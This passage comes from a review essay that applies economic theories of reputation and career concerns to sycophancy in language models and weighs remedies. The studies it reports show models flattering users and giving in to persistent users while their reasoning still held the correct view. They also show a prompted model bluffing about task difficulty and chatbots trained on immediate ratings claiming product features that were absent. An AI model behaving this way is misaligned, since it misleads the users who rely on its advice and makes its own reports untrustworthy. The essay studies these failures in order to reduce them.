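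To see how much such reports harm a user, suppose again that half of all agents are honest and half are able. Compared with doing the work herself, she gains 0.25 on average by delegating an easy task and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one. If all agents were honest, she would gain 0.125 per task. If the strategic half bluff on 56% of their hard tasks, 14% of all tasks are hard ones that she delegates by mistake, which lowers her gain by 0.063 per task, or about half. Knowing about the bluffing doesn't help her, because tasks with a high report still succeed 70% of the time and accepting the report is still her best choice.

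Over both rounds and all 100 states, a user who takes reports at face value loses 68% of the benefit she would have gotten from honest agents. The researchers calculate that 71% of this loss would remain even if she knew exactly how strategic agents report. Holmström's evaluator can subtract the slant she expects, but this user can't recover information the reports leave out, just as the student whose chatbot gives every essay an 85 can't tell which essays are better.

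The 68% figure depends on assumptions about unobserved behaviour. The researchers measured only the first round and assumed that strategic agents bluff on every hard task in the second round, which accounts for 66% of the loss. They also assumed that less able agents bluff as often as able ones, although the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often in a follow-up where the prompt called it less able. The loss was 85% with the wording that produced the least informative reports.

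A larger share of able agents would reduce the harm. But if every agent were strategic, a trusting user would benefit from them only if at least 64% were able.

The experiment shows that a language model can trade present income against future trust when a prompt gives it both and tells it to maximise the total. Ordinary chatbots aren't given that instruction. The user in the experiment was a formula, with no opinion for the model to agree with. If anything, the result is closer to the exaggeration in Cheng and Reshidi's theory than to sycophancy.

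### Does flattery fade as a conversation goes on?

Holmström's model predicts that slant falls as the evaluator becomes certain of the AI's quality. Long conversations seem a natural place to test this, but most studies of them measure only how long a model resists pressure. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on their SYCON Bench, in which a user objects to a model's position over five rounds, and recorded the round in which each model first gave way. GPT-4o averaged 4.67 out of 5 in debates, where the prompt had assigned it a side, but 2.92 when the user's question contained a false assumption and 1.23 when it contained a stereotype.

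*FIGS* points out that the user in SYCON Bench never gives a valid reason to change position. A model that ignored every argument would therefore get a perfect score. The benchmark also covers too few rounds to show much of a trend.

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, extended the conversations to 25 turns and used another language model to play a user who is persistent, mistaken and impossible to persuade. On questions with a false assumption, between 25% and 51% of the answers from four commercial models had failed by the fifth turn, and between 65% and 97% by the twenty-fifth. These totals can only rise, so they don't show whether the tendency to agree grows or fades. A better measure is the share of the answers still standing at the start of each period that fell during it, which follows from their figures:

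| Model | Turns 2–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–20 | Turns 21–25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 86% | 43% | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 52% | 38% | 33% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 34% | 21% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23% | 27% | 15% | 11% | 17% |

The rates mostly decline after the tenth turn, as Holmström's model predicts, though the later figures for Gemini rest on seven answers or fewer. But the rates would decline even if the models never changed their behaviour, because the answers most likely to fall do so first. Suppose half of the answers have a 50% chance of falling in each period and the other half have a 10% chance. The rate among the remaining answers is then 30% in the first period, 24% in the second and 19% in the third. The condition that should reduce slant is also missing, because the simulated user never forms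 a settled view of the model's quality.

Longer relationships show a different pattern. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten everyday conflicts from Reddit in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no background, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short profile of the student based on that history.

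The profile raised the share of replies that found no fault with the user by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The full history raised it by 12, 2 and 4 points. For Llama 4 Scout, the history raised it by 25 points and the profile made no significant difference. Neither made a significant difference for GPT-5.1.

This only appears to contradict the prediction, because the theory is about how well the evaluator knows the AI, and a profile gives the AI information about the evaluator. The prompt that came with the profile also included an instruction to personalise the answer. Some of the effect had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated conversations of the same length added 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini. The students had also built their histories with GPT-4.1 Mini, so the other models had no reputation with them to protect.

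One result does fit a related theory, Prendergast's, in which an employee needs a hint of his boss's opinion before he can conform to it. When the models explained political issues, a student's history moved the explanations towards the student's views only if the model could infer those views. But any system that adapts to its users would show the same pattern, whatever the reason it adapts.

None of these studies varied how certain the user was of the AI's quality. The Confidence Game came closer, because its prompt stated the user's beliefs. The model bluffed about 15 points more when the user saw a 90% chance that it was honest than when she saw a 10% chance, and the difference for ability was about the same. This suggests that the model exaggerates more when the user trusts it, but it doesn't show the effect of certainty, because a user who sees a 10% chance of honesty is as certain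 as one who sees a 90% chance.

### Is the model taking the user's word for it?

A model might also agree with a user because it treats her opinion as evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives A an 80% probability. A user who is right 60% of the time says B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B rises from 20% to 27%, so the model should still answer A. It should switch only if it estimates that she is right more than 80% of the time. On this view, a sycophantic model overestimates how often its users are right.

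Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, make this case for factual questions. They took multiple-choice questions that recent GPT and Claude models had answered correctly, added a claim that a wrong option was right, and varied who made the claim. The models followed experts and reference works far more often than they followed users. When a source came with a record of past accuracy, the models followed it more often if the record was better. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's answer.

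The most direct test of a reputation motive varied the audience. In one condition, the prompt said that the user would see the answer and might respond, and in the other, that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim moved the models' answers by about the same amount in both conditions. An adviser who agreed only to please the user should have stopped agreeing when the user couldn't see the answer.

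This is probably the best evidence against career concerns as an explanation of factual sycophancy, but it isn't decisive. In both conditions, the prompt stated that the model's score depended only on being correct, which may have removed the motive the comparison was meant to detect. A habit of agreeing that began as a way to win approval could also persist when nobody is watching. And models were slightly more likely to follow an unsupported claim from the user than from a neutral third party.

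In the same study, the less sycophantic model, Claude Opus 5, also turned down more good advice. It adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. For suggestions from trustworthy sources, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake.

Other findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that models are only weighing evidence. Tang and colleagues examined the written reasoning that some models produce before answering. In the turns they analysed where a model gave in, the reasoning still contained the correct position 50% to 89% of the time, depending on the model and the type of question. In one conversation, a user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that sensors in the road detect metal, but agreed with the user at the twelfth turn. In its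 reasoning, it had described agreeing as a lie and planned a correction, which the answer left out.

Emotional appeals, which carry no evidence about traffic lights, were also the tactic most closely associated with weakening. The models' positions weakened in 44.3% of turns where the user made one. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produces an answer, but the models' beliefs don't seem to have changed.

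The two studies may be observing different things. Shapira and colleagues tested a single claim or challenge, whereas SPINE's user keeps arguing until the model gives in. A model could treat the first objection as evidence and later agree only because continuing to disagree achieves nothing. The evidence account is also narrower than its name suggests. The researchers found no consistent sign that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with excessive praise or with siding with users in personal disputes. In such a dispute, the user's belief that she was right is weak evidence that she was.

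### Sensitivity to wording

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found in 106 models that hesitant users won agreement more often than confident ones, the reverse of what we would expect if models treated opinions as evidence. The questions concerned choices with no correct answer, such as what to name a cat. Models agreed with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" 27 percentage points more often than with the same sentence ending in "right?". Part of the gap may arise because "maybe" makes the claim weaker and so easier to accept, but a gap of 21 points remained when the user asked only whether to go with Luna.

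Many newer models agreed less often when the sentence ended in "right?" than when the user asked neutrally whether Luna was the better choice. This resembles Morris's honest adviser, who avoids praise because flatterers praise. But a model with this motive should also agree less when a user says "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question. Instead, this statement raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average across all of them. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less after "right?" and 48 points more after the plain statement.

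A system that managed its reputation would respond to what the user wants, however she phrases it, and so would a system that weighed her opinion as evidence. Parikh concludes that the newer models instead react to the form of the request, and suggests that training against sycophancy may have used questions like these. That would also explain why four series of openly published models, whose training may have lacked such a step, showed no resistance to "right?" at any stage.

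### Inside the network

Researchers have also traced how a user's opinion affects a model's answer. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads that move information from one part of the text to another. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used questions that a model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion but got wrong when the user endorsed a wrong option.

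They ran each question with and without the opinion. Then they copied the model's internal activity from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, and checked whether the correct answer came back. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying began to restore the answer at around layer 12, although the model doesn't select an answer until layer 17. The opinion therefore takes effect before the model looks up the answer and influences what it retrieves. Switching off a few early attention heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion.

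Eight of the ten heads most important for carrying the user's opinion stayed the same when the user described the wrong answer instead of naming it. Only four stayed the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?", and some of the others seemed to suppress the model's original answer rather than promote a new one. Benchmarks count both agreeing with a user's opinion and abandoning an answer when questioned as sycophancy, but the two behaviours have partly separate causes, at least in small models.

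Shapira and colleagues looked for overlap between sycophancy and useful learning from context. In each of two small open models, they set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero, choosing ones that supported sycophancy. Sycophancy fell and most other abilities survived, but the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples of reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours share some of the same weights but not all. This is also a reason to be cautious about switching off heads, since a model can stay accurate on plain questions and still lose the ability to accept a correct suggestion.

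These results show how an opinion changes an answer, but not whether a concern for reputation produced the mechanism. Training could have strengthened the same heads by rewarding either agreement or attention to useful information.

### Caring how one appears

A model from psychology comes closer to measuring a concern for appearances. Erica Yoon and colleagues developed it in 2020 to explain why people say that a terrible cake "wasn't amazing". It assumes that a speaker chooses words by their total value:

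value = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

The information term increases with how well the listener can work out the speaker's true opinion, and the kindness term increases with how good the listener feels. The impression term measures how well the words convey the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to be seen to have. "It wasn't amazing" scores well on the impression term because it hints at the truth and shows that the speaker was trying to be nice. The weights come from fitting the formula to people's choices.

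*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fits it to older models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The researchers gave the models the stories from the original experiments, including the speaker's true opinion from one to five stars, and eight possible replies. The paper predicts that a sycophantic speaker would put a high weight on seeming kind and low weights on being informative and being kind.

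The models showed this pattern when the prompt told them to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback, and it became sharper when they could reason briefly before answering. Without such an instruction, the models that reasoned leaned towards being informative. People gave impressions less weight when they were trying to be kind (0.44) than when they were trying to be informative (0.62), whereas the instruction to be kind raised this weight in the language models.

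The impression term covers how the speaker comes across in a single exchange, which people care about even with strangers they will never meet again, so it is not quite a career concern. The prompt also supplied the goal, as in the Confidence Game. But researchers could use the method to separate manners from reputation by telling the model that the listener would, or would not, decide afterwards whether to ask it again.

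## Which ways of judging answers weaken the incentive to flatter?

If AI systems flatter because of how people judge their answers, judging those answers differently should reduce flattery. This should hold whether a system is protecting its standing or has only learned what earns approval, because both incentives depend on the evaluator's verdict. Economists have proposed several changes to how employees and experts are judged, and researchers have tried two of them on language models. Some replace flattery with a different distortion.

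### Making ratings matter less

Prendergast showed that a firm may do better without performance pay, because a worker who gains nothing by pleasing the boss has no reason to lie to her. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, notes that such a worker, though fully honest, makes the least possible effort.

For a chatbot, the equivalent is to give users' ratings less weight in training. In the earlier example, a model agrees with false claims 20% of the time and gets one extra point for agreeing. If raters also give a point for a clear explanation, which the model provides half the time, training at a pressure of 1 raises agreement to 40% and clear explanations to 73%. Halving the weight on ratings limits the rise in agreement to 29%, but it also limits the rise in clear explanations to 62%.

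In the same example, the one-point penalty on agreement avoids this loss, leaving clear explanations at 73%. Shapira and colleagues proved that the smallest penalty needed to stop sycophancy from increasing changes the trained model less than any other way of doing so. But developers would need to recognise when the user is wrong, since a penalty on all agreement would also make the model less likely to confirm true claims.

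Putting less weight on ratings would probably have mixed effects on sycophancy itself. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, stronger selection for high scores increased sycophancy on some questions and reduced it on others, so weaker selection should also help on some questions and hurt on others.

Encouraging honesty may not have to reduce effort. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a well-designed contract can get Prendergast's worker both to investigate properly and to report truthfully. Unlike Prendergast's boss, AI developers also have questions with known answers. They can reward accuracy on those and rely less on ratings for other questions.

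### Hiding the evaluator's opinion

A yes-man needs to know what the boss thinks. In the earlier example of a job that might take 20 weeks, the boss's own guess had an error variance of 4. Combining it with an honest report would reduce the variance to 2, but if the employee has overheard a hint of her opinion, his report reduces it only to 3. The hint therefore halves the value of his advice. She loses nothing by keeping her opinion to herself, because she can combine it with his report afterwards.

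Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested something similar on chatbots in *Ask Don't Tell* (2026). They started with 40 yes/no questions that have no clear answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements, some plain and some beginning with words like "I believe" or "I am convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all of them, and the last two also graded the replies for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15.

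Replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy than replies to questions, which scored close to zero. Scores also rose with the user's certainty, although Parikh found that models agreed more with hesitant users than with confident ones. The two studies used different wordings, and models seem to be sensitive to wording.

The researchers then compared three ways of handling a statement. Their estimates imply these reductions in the odds of a higher sycophancy score:

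| Treatment | Reduction in the odds |
| --- | --- |
| The model is told not to be sycophantic | 46% |
| The model turns the statement into a question, then answers it | 62% |
| Another model writes the question, and the answering model sees only that | 81% |

The last treatment is the closest to Prendergast's setting, because the answering model never receives the opinion. In a separate comparison, changing "I believe" to "the user believes" still gave the model the opinion and reduced the odds by only 21%, while telling the model not to be sycophantic halved them.

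Some of the improvement is automatic, since a reply to a neutral question has no stated opinion to agree with. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the advice became more accurate. Dubois and colleagues warn that rewriting may subtly change the user's meaning and may give less reassurance to people who need it. Rewriting would also work less well for quarrels like the ones Klem and Peters studied, because people reveal their opinion through the facts they choose to mention.

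Telling a model not to flatter can go wrong. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested six models on moral judgements, preferences and debates, using wording that signalled the user's confidence without adding evidence. An instruction against sycophancy made Llama more sycophantic. It made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus over-correct and disagree with the user more than they did without the instruction.

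### Judging by results

A user who rates advice at the end of a conversation is partly rating her own expectations, which the AI has just influenced. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose asking for the rating after she has seen what happened. Real outcomes can take months and may be harmful, so the researchers simulate them.

Researchers trained small Llama models to advise shoppers. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask about three products. A larger Llama model played the shoppers, decided whether to buy, and chose the better of two conversations. In one version it chose between the conversations immediately, and in the other it was first told whether the product met the requirement.

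With immediate feedback, shoppers' satisfaction rose during training while their actual benefit fell below zero, because the chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. Feedback in hindsight removed the incentive to do this. The simulated outcomes don't need to be perfectly accurate, as long as they don't depend on what the chatbot said, because the chatbot then can't improve them by describing a product more favourably.

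The researchers also had 200 people try one of the two resulting chatbots. In the table, the actual benefit is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback in hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
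| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned the outcome, so no survey at the end of the conversation would have revealed the problem.

The effect on sycophancy was much smaller. On TrustLLM, a general benchmark where lower sycophancy scores are better, the original model scored 0.685. Training on immediate feedback raised this to 0.700, and training on feedback in hindsight lowered it to 0.667. The shoppers had requirements rather than opinions, so the training mainly discouraged false claims about products. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simulated outcome may not capture decisions with complicated, long-term consequences. It is also unclear what would count as the outcome when a user asks about a quarrel or a poem.

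Judging advisers by results can also make them too cautious. In the experiment, people who didn't buy got no further information, like the readers in Camara and Dupuis's example who skip a film after a bad review. An adviser could therefore protect its record by telling people not to act.

### Rewarding success

Lukyanov and Vlasova (2026), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, propose a bonus to counter this caution. In their model, an expert recommends either a risky option or a safe one, and the public learns from the outcome only if somebody chooses the risky one.

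Suppose the expert's standing will be 50 after safe advice, 60 after a success and 20 after a failure. Recommending the risky option is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 75%. If the client would gain as much from a success as they would lose from a failure, the right threshold is 50%. A bonus for success that is worth 20 points of standing brings the expert's threshold down to 50%, but a bonus of 60 brings it down to 30%. (The example keeps the three standings fixed, although in the full model they depend on the threshold.)

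Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that a principal can reach any higher rate of risky advice by choosing the right bonus. With a large enough bonus, the expert recommends the risky option almost every time. They assume that failures are especially revealing when an expert's reputation is high, so a respected expert may need a larger bonus. *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback* (2025), their repeated version, gives a reason for this assumption. Clients put more effort into following advice from someone they trust, so a failure is harder to blame on the client.

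They also conclude that experts give safer advice if a gatekeeper blocks more risky recommendations. This result is less convincing because it depends on their odd assumption that an expert whose risky advice is blocked gets nothing, not even the value of an existing reputation. If the expert instead kept the reputation that safe advice would have earned, the gatekeeper would not change the threshold.

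A bonus for success makes an adviser less cautious, but it doesn't reduce flattery and could make it worse. Someone who is excited about a business plan wants to hear that she should go ahead, and the adviser can earn the bonus only if she does. Evaluators would therefore have to count failures too, and find out what happened to people the adviser discouraged.

### Checking at random

In Cheng and Reshidi's theory, a user could remove the model's reason to flatter by choosing at random which answers to check, before reading any of them. The model would then exaggerate instead. In the diet example, if she checked only one answer in ten, the weaker model would report 4.7 kilos when its best estimate was 4.

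The drawback is that she has to spend time checking answers she has no reason to doubt. Most people probably won't do this for long, so random checks may suit companies and auditors better than individual users.

### Choosing what the evaluator sees

A general rule from Dewatripont and colleagues predicts whether extra information about an AI will strengthen or weaken its incentive to flatter. Once the evaluator has seen how good an answer looks, extra information strengthens the incentive if more slant would make that information more favorable to the AI, and weakens the incentive if more slant would make the information less favorable.

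The rule explains why independent test scores weaken the incentive. If two AIs give answers that look like a 6, the one that slants more got there with a lower-quality answer, so it will tend to do worse on the test. In the earlier one-answer example, one test reduced the slant from 1/2 to 1/3, and four such tests reduce it to 1/6. But the tests also reduce the incentive to take care over an answer by the same proportion, and they work only if the company can't tune its model to them.

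Publishing a noisy sycophancy score would have no effect in this model. The evaluator has already worked out how much slant to expect, so she would attribute any surprising score to measurement error and learn nothing about quality from it. Dewatripont and colleagues prove that such information leaves the incentive unchanged. But real users don't know how much slant to expect, so they could learn from the score.

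Prat asks whether the evaluator should see an adviser's decisions or only their consequences. Prat's central example can be adapted to a chatbot that predicts whether users' plans will work. Half of the plans work, and half of the chatbots are strong. A strong chatbot recognises every plan that works, but its evidence on plans that fail is no better than a coin toss. A weak chatbot's evidence is no better than a coin toss on any plan.

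Suppose the user sees each prediction, later learns whether the plan would have worked, and expects honesty. Her belief that the chatbot is strong is then:

| Prediction | The plan works | The plan fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It will work | 67% | 50% |
| It will fail | 0% | 50% |

Predicting success never makes a chatbot look weaker than predicting failure does, and sometimes makes it look stronger. Every chatbot therefore approves every plan and is right half the time, and the user can't tell strong chatbots from weak ones. If she instead learns only whether the prediction was right, her belief that the chatbot is strong is 60% after a right prediction and 33% after a wrong one. (Prat's paper prints 40% for the second figure, an arithmetic slip.) The chatbot then does best by following its evidence, which makes it right 62.5% of the time.

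Showing the user a chatbot's predictions is sometimes better than hiding them. If strong chatbots wrongly approved no more than a quarter of failing plans, instead of half, they could be honest even when the user saw their predictions, and seeing them would help her identify the strong chatbots. If strong chatbots were unusually good at recognising plans that fail, however, visible predictions would lead to constant criticism instead of constant approval.

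Prat also shows that evaluators who see consequences more reliably can safely see more of the decisions. As possible evidence, Prat cites a study by Lakonishok and colleagues in which pension funds did worse than mutual funds, even though professionals monitored the pension funds more closely. The two kinds of fund differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

Users can't avoid seeing a chatbot's answers, but companies can decide what their raters see. For example, a company could judge a coding agent by whether its program works, without showing raters a plan that might impress them by sounding like an expert's.

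### Comparing two advisers

The most hopeful result for honesty comes from Hörner and Onuchic (2026). In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, a judge hears from two advisers, an expert who knows the answer and a quack who knows nothing, and chooses between them. Both want to be chosen. One of their applications is people comparing two chatbots, only one of which has access to the relevant information.

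Suppose the right answer is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and the judge has a rough figure that may be off by up to 25 either way. If only one answer is within 25 of her figure, she knows it comes from the expert. If both answers are within 25 and the quack guesses at random across the whole range, the two are equally likely to be the expert's.

The incentives depend on how she breaks these ties. If she tosses a coin, the quack should always say 50, because she will find 50 plausible half the time and 100 only a quarter of the time. But she can favour the less expected answer just enough to cancel this advantage. When plausible, a guess of 50 then wins 42% of the time and a guess of 100 wins 83%. Both have a 21% chance of winning overall, so the quack gains nothing by playing safe, and the expert does best by telling the truth.

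The judge picks the expert 79% of the time, and Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other selection rule or form of debate would do better. She never has to choose an answer that she finds less credible. Ottaviani and Sørensen's evaluator can't reward two equally credible advisers differently, because an adviser's payoff in their model depends directly on her belief.

Companies could try this by asking raters to favour the less expected answer when they can't decide. The instruction would need care, since a rater who always chose the less expected answer would encourage exaggeration. It would also go against raters' tendency to favour agreement. Even recognising an expert can be difficult. Hörner and Onuchic cite an experiment by Alysandratos and colleagues in which many people failed to identify the expert when comparing expert and populist advice.

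The quack again avoids extreme guesses if correct answers cluster around the middle or one adviser has a better reputation. If the judge initially gives one chatbot a 60% chance of being the expert, that chatbot will keep its guesses between about 17 and 83 when it doesn't know the answer. At 80%, it will keep them between about 38 and 62. This is a reason to hide brand names from raters.

The game also has worse equilibria, including one in which neither adviser says anything informative. The result also requires one adviser to be better informed than the other, whereas raters in ordinary training usually compare two answers from the same model.

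### Which remedies have been tested on AI?

In the studies reviewed here, only hiding the opinion and judging in hindsight were tested directly on language models, and both tests were narrow. Dubois and colleagues studied single replies graded by other models, while Liang and colleagues trained small models mainly on shopping advice. Neither study made a model's future use depend on its reputation, so the results would be useful even if career concerns played no part in sycophancy.

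| Remedy | Main side effect | Evidence from language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give ratings less weight | Weakens other qualities that raters reward | Indirect and mixed |
| Hide the user's opinion | May change the question or withhold reassurance | Large reduction in sycophancy scores |
| Ask for ratings after the outcome | May favour advice not to act | Much better shopping advice, slightly less sycophancy |
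| Reward success | May encourage risky plans | None; theory only |
| Check answers at random | Some exaggeration | None; theory only |
| Show independent test scores | Less incentive to take care | None; theory only |
| Show consequences but not decisions | Can make strong advisers harder to identify | None; theory and weak evidence from investment funds |
| Favour the less expected of two equally credible answers | Exaggeration if the judge goes too far | None; theory only |
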